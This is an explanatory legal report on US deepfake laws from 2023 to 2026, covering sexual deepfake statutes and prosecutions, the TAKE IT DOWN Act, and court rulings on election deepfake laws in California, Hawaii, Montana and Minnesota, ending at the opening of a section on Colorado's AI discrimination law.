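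## 2023 to 2026: sexual deepfakes become a crime in nearly every state

At the start of 2023, only a handful of states had a law on sexual deepfakes. Virginia and California had acted in 2019, and Hawaii and Georgia followed in 2021, according to MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes*. Prosecutors elsewhere had to charge other crimes. On Long Island, Patrick Carey had posted altered sexual pictures of young women from his old school along with their personal details. New York had no offense that covered a fake, so prosecutors relied on charges such as stalking and on one genuine image of an underage girl. In April 2023, Carey got six months in jail and ten years' probation. A New York law against sharing sexual deepfakes took effect that November.

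In 2024, MultiState reports, 22 states passed 29 laws on explicit deepfakes. Ballotpedia's counts show how quickly the rest followed:

| Date | States with any deepfake law | States with a law on sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | not given | 32 |
| July 2025 | 47 | 45 |
| January 2026 | 47 | 46 |
| July 2026 | 49 | 48 |

The well-known figure of 47 states comes from Ballotpedia's *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* (2025). It includes any state with at least one deepfake law, even one on elections or fraud, so the 47 states had not necessarily made the same act a crime.

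*49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026, Ballotpedia) has the latest figures. Missouri and Alaska account for the rise during 2026. In April, Missouri's governor signed a bill on sharing, or threatening to share, sexual pictures made or altered digitally (Missouri Governor's Office, *Governor Kehoe Signs Three Bills into Law*). In May, Alaska's legislature passed a large crime bill that bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material (KTOO, 2026, *Alaska Legislature passes sweeping crime bill raising age of consent to 18*), and the bill became law in June without the governor's signature.

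Ohio has no deepfake law at all. New Mexico is probably the only other state without a law on sexual deepfakes. It has one on election deepfakes, but its bills on sexual ones had failed by late 2025. *Senate Passes Johnson, Blessing Bill Criminalizing AI Child Pornography* (Ohio Senate, 2026) reports that the Ohio Senate approved Senate Bill 163 in May. Six months later, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that the state still had no substantial AI rules. News From The States reported that the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and others had objected to the bill, though not to its ban on AI child abuse images.

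### Why the counts disagree

404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now* called Michigan the 48th state to act when Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed House Bill 4047 on August 26, 2025. Ballotpedia's total stayed at 47 because it already included Michigan for its 2023 laws on election deepfakes. In 2026, Ballotpedia's *15 Deepfake Bills Enacted So Far This Year* still gave 47 and named Alaska, Missouri and Ohio as the states without a law. The 404 Media article also describes laws as "either pending or enacted" everywhere except New Mexico and Missouri, which makes 48 states but counts pending bills as well as laws. The 48 states in Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo's study likewise include some that had only introduced a bill.

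Ballotpedia also counts only bills introduced since 2019, so its tracker leaves out older state laws on computer-generated images of child abuse, which date back to the 1990s, according to its *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025).

Public Citizen's *Tracker*, last updated in October 2025, lists enacted laws in 46 states. In 44 of them, at least one law covers people of any age, while Mississippi and West Virginia protected only minors. Ballotpedia counts 36 states with laws on both child abuse material and adult images as of July 2026. Its count is probably lower because a general law on intimate images covers children without mentioning child abuse material. Ballotpedia's January 2026 page gave the same count as 18, down from 33 six months earlier. That figure appears to be outdated, since there was no wave of repeals.

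None of these totals separates crimes from civil claims. MultiState says only that "over half" of the states have criminalized explicit deepfakes. Its history of these laws shows why the two are hard to separate. The first laws in California and Illinois only let victims sue, while Texas, New York and Minnesota created crimes in 2023. California then added a crime in 2025. A state may also make fakes of children a crime but give adults only a right to sue, or no legal remedy.

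### Six statutes compared

Most states extended a law on real intimate images to cover fakes. WashU Law's *Regulating AI CSAM and Intimate Images* notes that California did so with Senate Bill 926, while Louisiana wrote separate deepfake crimes. The two approaches can produce similar results, and the elements of each offense matter more than the approach. The table covers images of adults.

| State | Is making the image enough? | What the offender must know or intend | Longest sentence for a first offense |
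|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona (2025) | No | Intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce | 6 months |
| California (2025) | No | Knew or should have known that sharing would cause serious distress, and it did | 6 months |
| Florida (2022, widened in 2025) | Yes, since 2025 | Acted willfully and maliciously | 5 years |
| Louisiana (2023) | No | Knew that the material was a deepfake | 30 years |
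| Michigan (2025) | Yes | Knew or should have known that it would cause harm | 1 year, or 3 in aggravated cases |
| Minnesota (2023) | No | Knew or should have known that the person did not consent | About 1 year, or 3 in aggravated cases |

In Michigan, making a sexual deepfake without the subject's written consent is a misdemeanor even if no one else sees it, with a fine of up to $3,000, according to 404 Media. The offense becomes a felony if the victim loses money, or if the maker wants to profit or harass, runs a site or app for creating deepfakes, has a previous conviction, or posts the image on any website. Because of that last condition, nearly every deepfake that spreads online from Michigan could lead to a felony charge.

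California's law covers a person who both creates and distributes the image, so it does not seem to reach a student who only forwards someone else's picture. Prosecutors must also show that the victim suffered serious emotional distress. Minnesota's law covers anyone who intentionally spreads a deepfake. It also lets prosecutors use information posted with the picture to prove who the victim is, so a fake with no visible face can qualify if the caption names the victim.

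Arizona extended its existing law on disclosing intimate images to cover what Orrick calls "realistic pictorial representations." The law requires an intent to harm someone, so it does not cover a person who shares a picture thoughtlessly, or one who runs a deepfake site for profit without meaning to harm the women shown. Michigan and Minnesota avoid excusing the site operator by treating profit as an aggravating factor.

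States also differ on whether labeling a deepfake as fake is a defense. Under Florida's statute, a disclaimer is no defense. Louisiana's 2023 law excludes material with a clear disclosure, visible throughout, that would tell a reasonable person the event never happened. California's criminal law covers only images that a reasonable person would believe to be authentic, so a prominent label might defeat a criminal charge there, but it would not defeat a victim's civil suit under the 2019 law. Louisiana's rule makes sense if the injury is deception, but it does not help a victim whose classmates are passing around a fake nude marked "AI".

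The range of penalties is hard to defend. A Louisiana judge can impose 10 to 30 years in prison for sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult, or only a fine. In California, the same act is punishable by at most six months in jail. Maryland, which widened its law on real images in 2025 to cover deepfakes, set a maximum of two years in prison and a $5,000 fine, according to Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes*.

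Penalties rise when the victim is a minor. California doubles its maximum sentence to a year. Louisiana makes it a crime merely to create or possess a sexual deepfake of a minor, with 5 to 20 years in prison. Many states punish sexual deepfakes of minors under their child sexual abuse statutes, which they have amended to include synthetic images. Those statutes carry some of the heaviest sentences in criminal law, and legislators wrote them with adult offenders in mind.

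### Cases in schools

Many of the people who make sexual deepfakes of minors are minors themselves. In December 2023 police in Miami arrested two boys, aged 13 and 14, over fake nudes of classmates. They faced felony charges under Florida's 2022 law, and their arrests were thought to be the first of their kind in the country.

A larger case began at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania. The school received a tip in November 2023 but did not call the police, and the images kept circulating. Investigators found 347 images and videos of about 60 girls. In December 2024 prosecutors charged two boys, who had been 14 at the time, with 59 counts each of sexual abuse of children, along with other offenses. Pennsylvania's new law on AI images did not take effect until later that month, so prosecutors had to charge them under older laws. A juvenile court later gave both boys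 probation and community service.

In December 2025, the Associated Press reported on a 13-year-old girl at a middle school in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana. Boys had been sharing AI-generated nudes of her and her friends on Snapchat, where messages disappear, and school staff could not find the pictures. When a boy showed one on the school bus, she hit him, and the school expelled her. The sheriff's office later charged two boys with ten counts each of disseminating images created by artificial intelligence. The state senator who wrote the law they were charged under believed this was its first prosecution, more than a year after it took effect.

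These statutes are useful mainly because they give prosecutors a lesser charge. The Lafourche counts came under Louisiana's 2024 law on AI images, not the 2023 law, which has a five-year minimum. Without a specific deepfake offense, a prosecutor may have to either charge a 14-year-old with producing child pornography, which in some states can lead to sex offender registration, or do nothing.

These cases are difficult even when the right offense exists. Police have to work out who made an image and who only passed it on, often after the app has deleted the evidence and a principal has questioned everyone involved. Intent is also uncertain, because a boy may say he thought it was a joke. That could matter in Arizona, where prosecutors must prove he wished to harm, but it matters less in Michigan, where they need only prove he should have known. Juvenile courts usually aim to rehabilitate and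 keep their files closed, so victims may never learn what happened to someone who is still in their class.

Some schools discipline students without waiting for a court. The Beverly Hills school district in California expelled five eighth graders in 2024 over fake nudes of 16 classmates. Expulsion is quicker than prosecution, but it leaves the pictures online, and the Lafourche case shows that schools can punish the wrong child.

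There seems to be no national tally of charges under these laws, and closed juvenile files would make one incomplete. The two "first" prosecutions suggest that charges were rare until recently, at least compared with the scale of the problem. Independent researchers counted 113,000 deepfakes uploaded to 35 sites in the first nine months of 2023, according to MultiState. Victims also have reasons not to go to the police or sue, which 404 Media describes as difficult, expensive and re-traumatizing in most cases.

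Federal prosecutors have brought some of the most serious cases against adults. William Haslach, a lunch monitor and traffic guard at a Minnesota school, took photos of children while at work and used AI to turn them into sexual images. CBS News reported that police found more than 690 altered images of at least 91 children. Haslach pleaded guilty to federal charges of trying to produce child pornography and making obscene images of child abuse.

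### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress left sexual deepfakes of adults almost entirely to the states until May 19, 2025, when President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether real or fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three years if it shows a minor. Threatening to publish a fake carries up to 18 months if it shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a minor.

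The act calls a fake image a "digital forgery" and covers it only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic one. For an adult victim, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended to cause harm or caused it, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. For a minor, they must show an intent to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or a sexual motive.

James Strahler, an Ohio man accused of making violent sexual deepfakes of former girlfriends and their families, pleaded guilty in 2026. Federal officials called his the first conviction under the act, and Ohio still had no state law against what he had published.

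The act's second part applies to platforms, which had a year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, sites and apps built around user content must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request must identify the image, state in good faith that the person did not consent, and include a signature and contact details. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty and can seek fines, but victims cannot sue a platform under the act.

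State law continues to apply alongside it, because the act does not preempt state laws on the same subject, as WashU Law notes. A state and the federal government can even prosecute the same person for the same picture. In practice they cover different ground:

- Michigan and Florida punish making a deepfake, while the federal crime begins with publication.
- Federal prosecutors rarely charge juveniles, so most school cases will stay in state courts.
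- States have little power over platforms because of Section 230. Michigan's law does not attempt it and is aimed at the person who makes the deepfake. Florida passed its own 48-hour removal duty in 2025, which a platform could challenge as inconsistent with Section 230.

The removal duty drew more criticism than the act's criminal provisions. A platform that removes an image in good faith is immune from liability, even if the image turns out to be lawful, but one that keeps it up risks a penalty. The act requires no hearing for the person who posted the image and sets no penalty for a false request. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in 2024, while Congress was still debating the bill, that companies without perfect detection tools would guess and remove too much.

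The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, also warned that platforms on good terms with the administration might ignore removal requests, since a single federal agency decides whom to pursue, while other platforms might be overwhelmed by false reports. The short deadline is still reasonable for the images the act targets, because a nude that stays up for two weeks while a company deliberates has already done most of its damage. The weak point is that the company must judge consent from one person's statement.

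### Free-speech objections

Courts have upheld laws on real intimate images, but no appellate court appears to have ruled on whether a state law against sexual deepfakes of adults is constitutional. The arguments so far concern particular drafting choices.

One issue is how a law treats public figures. In July 2025 the satirical cartoon *South Park* included a realistic fake of President Trump naked. The federal act's exclusion for matters of public concern should protect such a scene. Florida's malice requirement probably would too, but a prosecutor could argue otherwise, and a satirist with less money than a television network might not take the risk. An exemption for satire and public concern would take little protection away from victims, since fake nudes of private people are hardly ever satire or commentary. But a loosely drafted exemption could let people who harass women in politics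 describe their pictures as commentary.

Like California's 2019 law, Florida's refusal to accept a disclaimer raises the unsettled question of whether a state may restrict a fake that deceives nobody. A state can argue that a label does little to reduce the humiliation of the person depicted.

The phrase "should have known" is more open to constitutional challenge. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages, the Supreme Court held that a state cannot convict someone for a true threat without proving at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously ignored a substantial risk. Michigan's misdemeanor and the crimes in California and Minnesota all allow a conviction on less than recklessness for at least one element. A defender of these laws can answer that *Counterman* dealt only with threats, and that someone who makes a sexual image of a real person has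 chosen an obviously harmful act. But if the harm is obvious, prosecutors would seldom have difficulty proving recklessness, and legislators could have required it without making convictions much harder.

Punishing someone for making an image that nobody else sees raises a different constitutional problem. The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home, though it later allowed states to punish possession of child pornography. In 2008 the New Hampshire Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in the case of Marshall Zidel, a camp photographer who had put the faces of teenage campers on the bodies of adult women. It overturned his convictions because no child had taken part in a sexual act and he had been charged only with possessing the pictures.

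A federal appeals court disagreed in 2020, when it upheld the conviction of Clifford Mecham, a Texas man who had put his grandchildren's faces into adult pornography. It held that such images harm real, identifiable children and have no First Amendment protection. That is the sounder view for pictures of children, since the child is a victim even when the body is someone else's. The ruling does not settle whether Michigan may punish an adult for a private deepfake of another adult. The best argument for allowing it is that such files leak and the victim cannot prevent it. But Michigan must still prove that the maker knew or should have known that the image would cause harm, and an image that stays on one computer may cause none.

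Images of children who do not exist are the hardest to ban. Ohio legislative researchers raised *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the 2002 decision on virtual child pornography, as a possible obstacle to Senate Bill 163, which would punish possession as well as making and sending. An earlier proposal, described in slides for the Alaska Legislature, covered images of fully synthetic children only if they were obscene, as Texas's law does. Even with that limit, a ban on possession may not be constitutional. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* to dismiss a charge that Steven Anderegg had possessed obscene AI-generated images of children at home, but let the charges of producing and distributing them proceed. The government appealed.

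## 2024 to 2026: election deepfake laws in the courts

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's urged Democrats to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's primary opponent Dean Phillips, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to clone the voice. Kramer said he wanted to warn the country about artificial intelligence. Phillips's campaign said it knew nothing about the calls.

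New Hampshire had no deepfake law at the time, so prosecutors charged Kramer under older laws against suppressing votes and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognize it. They also argued that Biden was not a candidate because his name was not on the ballot. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of every charge. The Federal Communications Commission had fined him $6 million because the calls displayed a false caller ID.

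A deepfake statute might not have changed the verdict. Montana's 2025 law, for example, covers fakes of a candidate or party "on the ballot", so Kramer's lawyers could have made much the same argument under it. But the calls gave legislators elsewhere a real case to cite.

### Thirty states, two designs

Five states had election deepfake laws before 2024: Texas, California, Minnesota, Michigan and Washington. In 2026 Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* counted Maryland as the 30th. The group, which campaigns for these laws, described the states' progress as bipartisan.

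Some of the laws ban deceptive deepfakes for a period before an election, even if they are labeled. Others let people publish a deepfake if they label it as one. The two designs overlap, since a labeling law also bans unlabeled deepfakes, often with criminal penalties. California's 2024 law, AB 2839, combined the two designs.

| Law | When it applies | State of mind | Does a label make the deepfake lawful? |
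|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota (2023) | 90 days before a party convention, or once absentee voting begins | Knows it is a deepfake or is reckless about it, and it was made to injure a candidate or influence the result | No |
| California AB 2839 (2024) | 120 days before an election, and in some cases 60 days after | Knowledge and malice | Only for some, including satirists and candidates who fake themselves |
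| Hawaii Act 191 (2024) | From February of an election year through the general election | Recklessness | Yes |
| Montana SB 25 (2025) | Within 60 days of the start of voting | Knew or should have known it was a deepfake | Yes |

### California's ban on deceptive election content

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts videos as "Mr. Reagan", released a mock campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice ridiculed her candidacy. Elon Musk reposted it on X. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice like this "should be illegal", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. On September 17 Newsom signed AB 2839 and a companion law for online platforms, AB 2655. Kohls sued the same day. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humor, later joined the case.

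AB 2839 covered digitally made or altered images, audio and video that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. It banned distributing such material about a candidate or elected official if it was "reasonably likely" to harm the person's reputation or electoral prospects. It also banned fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in an election result. Anyone who received a prohibited deepfake could sue for damages and attorney's fees, even if the defendant had only reposted it.

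In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law in October 2024, leaving in place only a rule on audio-only labels (docket in Pollard, 2025). His final ruling granted the plaintiffs summary judgment (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). Both sides agreed that he had to apply at least strict scrutiny.

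Mendez found that the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as by topic, because it banned fakes that made a candidate look corrupt but allowed fakes that made the same candidate look heroic. It also set different rules for different speakers. A candidate could publish a deepfake of himself if he labeled it, but an ordinary critic who was not joking could not publish one of the candidate even with a label.

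California argued that the law resembled long-accepted limits on defamation and fraud. Mendez replied that both require actual harm, while AB 2839 punished speech that was merely likely to cause it. Defamation law also lets only the injured person sue. He wrote that AB 2839, by letting every recipient sue, allowed almost anyone to act as a "censorship czar".

Mendez accepted that the state met the first half of strict scrutiny, because protecting elections is a compelling interest and deepfakes threaten it. He cited the New Hampshire calls and research submitted by the state's expert. The law failed the second half, which requires the least restrictive means. California already had laws on defamation, privacy and copyright, and it could have paid for public education or replied to false posts. The state's expert said that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract,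 while the plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. Mendez held that California, which carried the burden of proof, had not shown that such alternatives would fail.

He also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might repel some voters and appeal to others, so nobody could reliably say whether it was "likely to harm" the candidate's prospects. When Mendez asked whether the Harris video fell under the law, the state's lawyer would not take a position.

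That refusal undercut the state's main argument against the satirists, that the law did not cover obvious jokes. Earlier in the case, California had said that a voter might think the Harris video was real. The law exempted satire only if it carried a label, which Mendez wrote would "kill the joke". The label had to say that someone had manipulated the content "for purposes of satire or parody", in letters so large that it would often fill the screen.

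California also cited *Moody v. NetChoice* and asked Mendez to weigh the law's valid applications against its invalid ones. He concluded that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time the state applies it, so its valid uses are not enough to uphold it. This part of his reasoning is the most useful to future challengers and the easiest for legislators to avoid, because they could write a law that covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones. That law would restrict more speech and still face strict scrutiny.

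### California's duties for platforms

AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million California users to remove some election deepfakes, label others, give users a way to report them, and respond to each report within 36 hours. Candidates, election officials and the state could sue a platform to force it to act.

X Corp. and the video site Rumble challenged the law, and Mendez ruled for them from the bench on August 5, 2025. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, rests entirely on Section 230, the federal liability shield for platforms. The plaintiffs' free speech claims remain undecided.

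California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), filed in March 2026, lists three arguments by the state and attacks each of them:

- The state says that Section 230 protects editorial judgment, and AB 2655 leaves platforms no judgment to exercise. X answers that forcing a platform to remove a post is exactly what the statute prevents.
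- The state says that platforms need not search for deepfakes, only respond to reports. X points out that they must also use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find copies of material they have already identified.
- The state says that platforms would be liable for disobeying a statute, not for publishing anything. X replies that every statutory claim would then escape Section 230.

X's arguments are stronger, especially the last, because a state could otherwise get around the immunity by passing any publishing rule as a statute. Mendez also relied on a second clause of Section 230, which protects companies that give users tools for restricting objectionable material. That ground looks weaker, because it is less clear that the clause protects a company that provides no such tools.

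The appeal also matters because platforms would have to judge reports about a large number of people. X's brief quotes Mendez's findings that at least 866 people would count as candidates under AB 2655 in the 2026 cycle, and that the undefined term "elected officials" might cover several hundred thousand people nationwide. A moderator would have 36 hours to determine, for example, whether a county commissioner in Ohio really made a certain remark.

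### Hawaii's warning labels

Hawaii's Act 191 prohibited distributing deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. It covered only communications that supported or opposed a candidate or ballot question, and only fakes that would convince a reasonable viewer. Anyone could comply by adding a disclaimer that the media was manipulated and showed events that did not occur. On video, the disclaimer had to stay up throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Creators who altered an existing recording also had to tell viewers where to find the original. Violators faced criminal and civil penalties as well as private lawsuits.

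The Babylon Bee sued again over Hawaii's act, and in January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park held it unconstitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* quotes her opinion at length. She found that the act restricted speech based on its content and went beyond defamation and fraud by punishing a speculative "risk" of harm. Like California's law, it failed strict scrutiny because it was not narrowly tailored.

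Hawaii argued that less restrictive alternatives would work less well, but did not deny that they existed. Experts for both sides testified about how effective the alternatives would be. The state's own expert agreed that people with better media literacy are more likely to spot political deepfakes, and objected only that teaching it would cost more than a ban. Park answered that the First Amendment does not let a state restrict speech for the sake of efficiency. She also found the act vague, because speakers would have to guess at the risk and officials could enforce it selectively based on their own guesses.

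### Montana and the pride flags

The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025) prohibits anyone "working in an official election capacity" from paying for or sponsoring an election message that they knew or should have known was a deepfake. The ban applies only if the image shows a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either, or to deceive a voter. Unlike California, Montana exempts satire without requiring a label. For other deepfakes, the sponsor can avoid liability by printing a prescribed sentence saying that AI has significantly edited the image and that the conduct shown "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful".

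A first finding by the state's Commissioner of Political Practices leads to civil penalties, a second goes to a prosecutor as a misdemeanor, and a third goes as a felony with up to two years in prison. Candidates and parties can also sue.

Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, runs a political committee called Accountability in State Government. In the spring of 2026 it mailed flyers with altered photos of candidates. Two showed candidates with pride flags and pronoun pins, to comment on bills they had supported. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a third targeted a candidate who had voted for a gas tax. It showed the candidate holding a gas pump that spewed dollar bills, with the price listed as an arm and a leg. The institute, which also represented Kohls in California, sued on Bartel's behalf in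 May, after three candidates had filed complaints and the commissioner had begun investigating.

On August 20, four months after the first complaint and the day before the court hearing, the commissioner concluded that the flyers were "humorous or outlandish" enough to count as satire (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*). If the commissioner was correct, Bartel had been right about the exemption, but had needed a lawyer and a federal lawsuit to get that answer.

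Judge Susan Watters issued a preliminary injunction on September 16, and the lawsuit continues. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she held that the commissioner's change of mind did not end the case, that the law restricts speech based on content and viewpoint, and that it probably fails strict scrutiny because Montana had not tailored it narrowly to the state's compelling interest in protecting elections.

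Montana's law was harsher than California's in some ways. Bartel's lawyers stressed that a sponsor could face prison for carelessness about whether an image was a deepfake, and that the state need not show any likely effect on the election. The statute seems to let a candidate collect up to $10,000 only after proving actual damages, though the lawyers wrote that no proof of loss was needed.

### Minnesota's first win

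Minnesota's 2023 law is in some respects the most restrictive of the four, since it has no exemption for labeled deepfakes and makes violations a crime. It covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had shared one of his videos, sued over the law in September 2024.

In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block the law but did not decide whether it was constitutional. She found Kohls had no standing, the legal right to sue, because the statute did not cover his labeled parodies. Franson had waited more than a year after the law passed, which undermined her claim that she needed urgent protection. Provinzino also excluded a declaration by one of the state's experts, Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception online. The declaration, which Hancock had prepared with help from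 ChatGPT, cited articles that do not exist.

The Minnesota and California rulings both involved Kohls's Harris parodies, and they differed largely because of what each state said about its law. Minnesota maintained that its law did not cover the videos, so Kohls had nothing to fear from it. California had told the court that a voter could mistake one of them for a real video. A state that wants to avoid an early ruling on its deepfake law therefore has good reason to interpret it narrowly, though it must then keep to that interpretation if it ever prosecutes someone.

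Kohls and Franson appealed. X Corp. also challenged the same law in April 2025, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, conflicts with Section 230 and is too vague. Its sister company xAI later filed a separate suit over Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. In July 2026, Bartel's lawyers listed only the rulings from California and Hawaii on the First Amendment question.

If a court reaches the merits, Minnesota will have difficulty defending the law. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in the state, struck down another Minnesota law, which punished knowingly or recklessly false statements about ballot questions. The deepfake law also refers to intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, wording that the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals criticized in 2024 for describing nearly all political speech. Minnesota's best reply is that the deepfake law covers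 only realistic fakes, while the law struck down in 2014 covered every kind of lie about a ballot question.

### Orders that protect only the people who sued

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a government policy for everyone when only a few people have sued. Watters cited the case when she limited her order to Bartel and his committee. The order would not have protected another Montana committee with an identical flyer. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reported that her order cleared the way for the committee's planned ads in that fall's legislative races.

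Mendez's 2025 orders have the same limit. The one on AB 2839 covers Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert, although his 2024 injunction, issued before *CASA*, was not limited to the plaintiff. The order on AB 2655 covers only X and Rumble, even though he wrote that the law conflicts with Section 230 when applied to any provider of an interactive online service. Facebook or YouTube could use his reasoning in its own suit but cannot enforce his order.

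A trial judge's opinion also does not bind other judges. In practice, a prosecutor would hesitate to bring a case after a federal court in the same state has explained how to defeat it, but a rival candidate with a private right to sue might not. For a small satirist, most of the threat is the cost of defending that lawsuit. *CASA* left class actions available, so a future plaintiff could try to sue on behalf of all political speakers in a state.

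California, Hawaii and Montana are all in the Ninth Circuit, so an appeals court decision there on free speech grounds would bind federal courts in all three states. The pending appeal over AB 2655 is unlikely to produce one, because it concerns Section 230. The three existing rulings are also not fully independent. Because the states share a circuit, the judges applied the same appellate precedents, and the later plaintiffs built their arguments on the earlier wins.

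### How strong is the states' case?

The best argument for these laws is that a realistic deepfake is closer to forgery than to an ordinary lie. Readers can ask for proof when a flyer claims that a senator took a bribe, but a recording of the senator asking for a bribe appears to be the proof. States already punish people who impersonate officials. A privacy group supporting California compared AB 2839 to those impersonation laws but conceded that it reached further. Montana's legislature compared a deepfake to forcing someone to speak on video under threat.

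The courts' faith in counter-speech is also open to question. Community Notes can correct posts on X but not phone calls or mailed flyers. Media literacy takes years to teach, and a fake released the night before an election leaves little time to reply. But New Hampshire's attorney general publicly denounced the Biden calls as fake within a day, before the polls opened, and Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate.

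This argument works best for a short period just before voting. California's law applied for 120 days and Hawaii's for about nine months, long enough for a candidate to answer almost any fake. Texas's 30-day window fits the argument better, though early voters may see a fake before the law applies. No court has decided whether a narrow window would be enough.

Evidence that deepfakes change votes is weak so far. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger showed people a fabricated political scandal and found a deepfake video no more convincing than the same story as text or audio. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined cases from elections around the world that year. Half involved no intent to deceive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The Alan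 Turing Institute, a British research center, found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result of the 2024 American election.

These findings do not rule out an effect in a local race decided by a few hundred votes, where nobody runs surveys and a single mailing can reach most of the voters. The November 2026 midterms are too recent for comparable research. But a state must prove that its restriction on speech is necessary, so the uncertainty weakens the states' case more than the plaintiffs'. The finding that deepfakes persuade no better than text also supports the plaintiffs' argument that deepfakes are another form of political falsehood, which the government generally may not police.

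Enforcement has been too sparse to show whether the laws deter anyone. Montana's commissioner dismissed the three complaints against Bartel. Vikki Goodwin's complaint in Texas probably came too early for the law to apply. Prosecutors had to use statutes written before voice cloning existed against Kramer, the most prominent defendant.

### What a state could still pass

Mendez suggested several narrower laws that might be valid. The safest would punish deliberate falsehoods about the time, place or manner of voting. Anyone can check such a statement against the official rules, and it harms voters whichever candidate it helps. In a 2018 case about political clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court said it does not doubt that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures. Hawaii's election fraud law already covers knowingly false information about voting,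 however it was made. But a law limited to these falsehoods would miss most campaign deepfakes, which make candidates appear to say things they never said and don't misstate the voting rules. Even the Biden call was ambiguous, since it implied, without quite saying so, that people who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November.

A state could also model its law on defamation, letting only the candidate sue and requiring proof of a false factual claim, actual malice and real damage. California's 2019 law, which remains in force, comes closer to this than AB 2839 did because only the candidate can sue. Its weakest point is probably that a court can stop the distribution without proof of actual harm. A law that followed the defamation model fully would be easier to defend in court, but it would add little to existing law. Damages awarded a year after the election would also not help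 a candidate who had lost.

Neutral labels for paid campaign ads are the most promising option for states that want to regulate more deepfakes. Wisconsin's 2024 law requires candidates and political committees to disclose AI-generated audio and video in their ads, whether the material flatters or attacks anyone. The law avoids the viewpoint problem and does not cover private satirists. Its label is also plainer than Montana's, which makes speakers declare that their own message falsely appears to be truthful. The Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on campaign ads in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) under a test less demanding than strict scrutiny.

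Mendez refused to apply that lighter test to California's satire label, and he read Ninth Circuit precedent as requiring strict scrutiny whenever a state compels speech that is not commercial. If that reading holds, western states would find it hard to defend even a modest label requirement for campaign ads, though courts elsewhere might accept one.

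## 2024 to 2026: Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and its replacement

New York City requires employers to measure bias in hiring software and publish the result, but not to act on it. By contrast, Colorado passed a law in May 2024 that required companies to take care that their software did not discriminate in major decisions about people. Democratic legislators promoted it as the country's first comprehensive AI law. Two years later, before the state had enforced any of it, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law about notices and appeals.

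### What the 2024 law required

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) on May 17, 2024. It applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected whether a Colorado resident got education, work, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the cost or terms of getting them. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and was capable of changing it. A score that counted for 20% of a hiring decision would qualify, although it would usually fall outside New York City's law.

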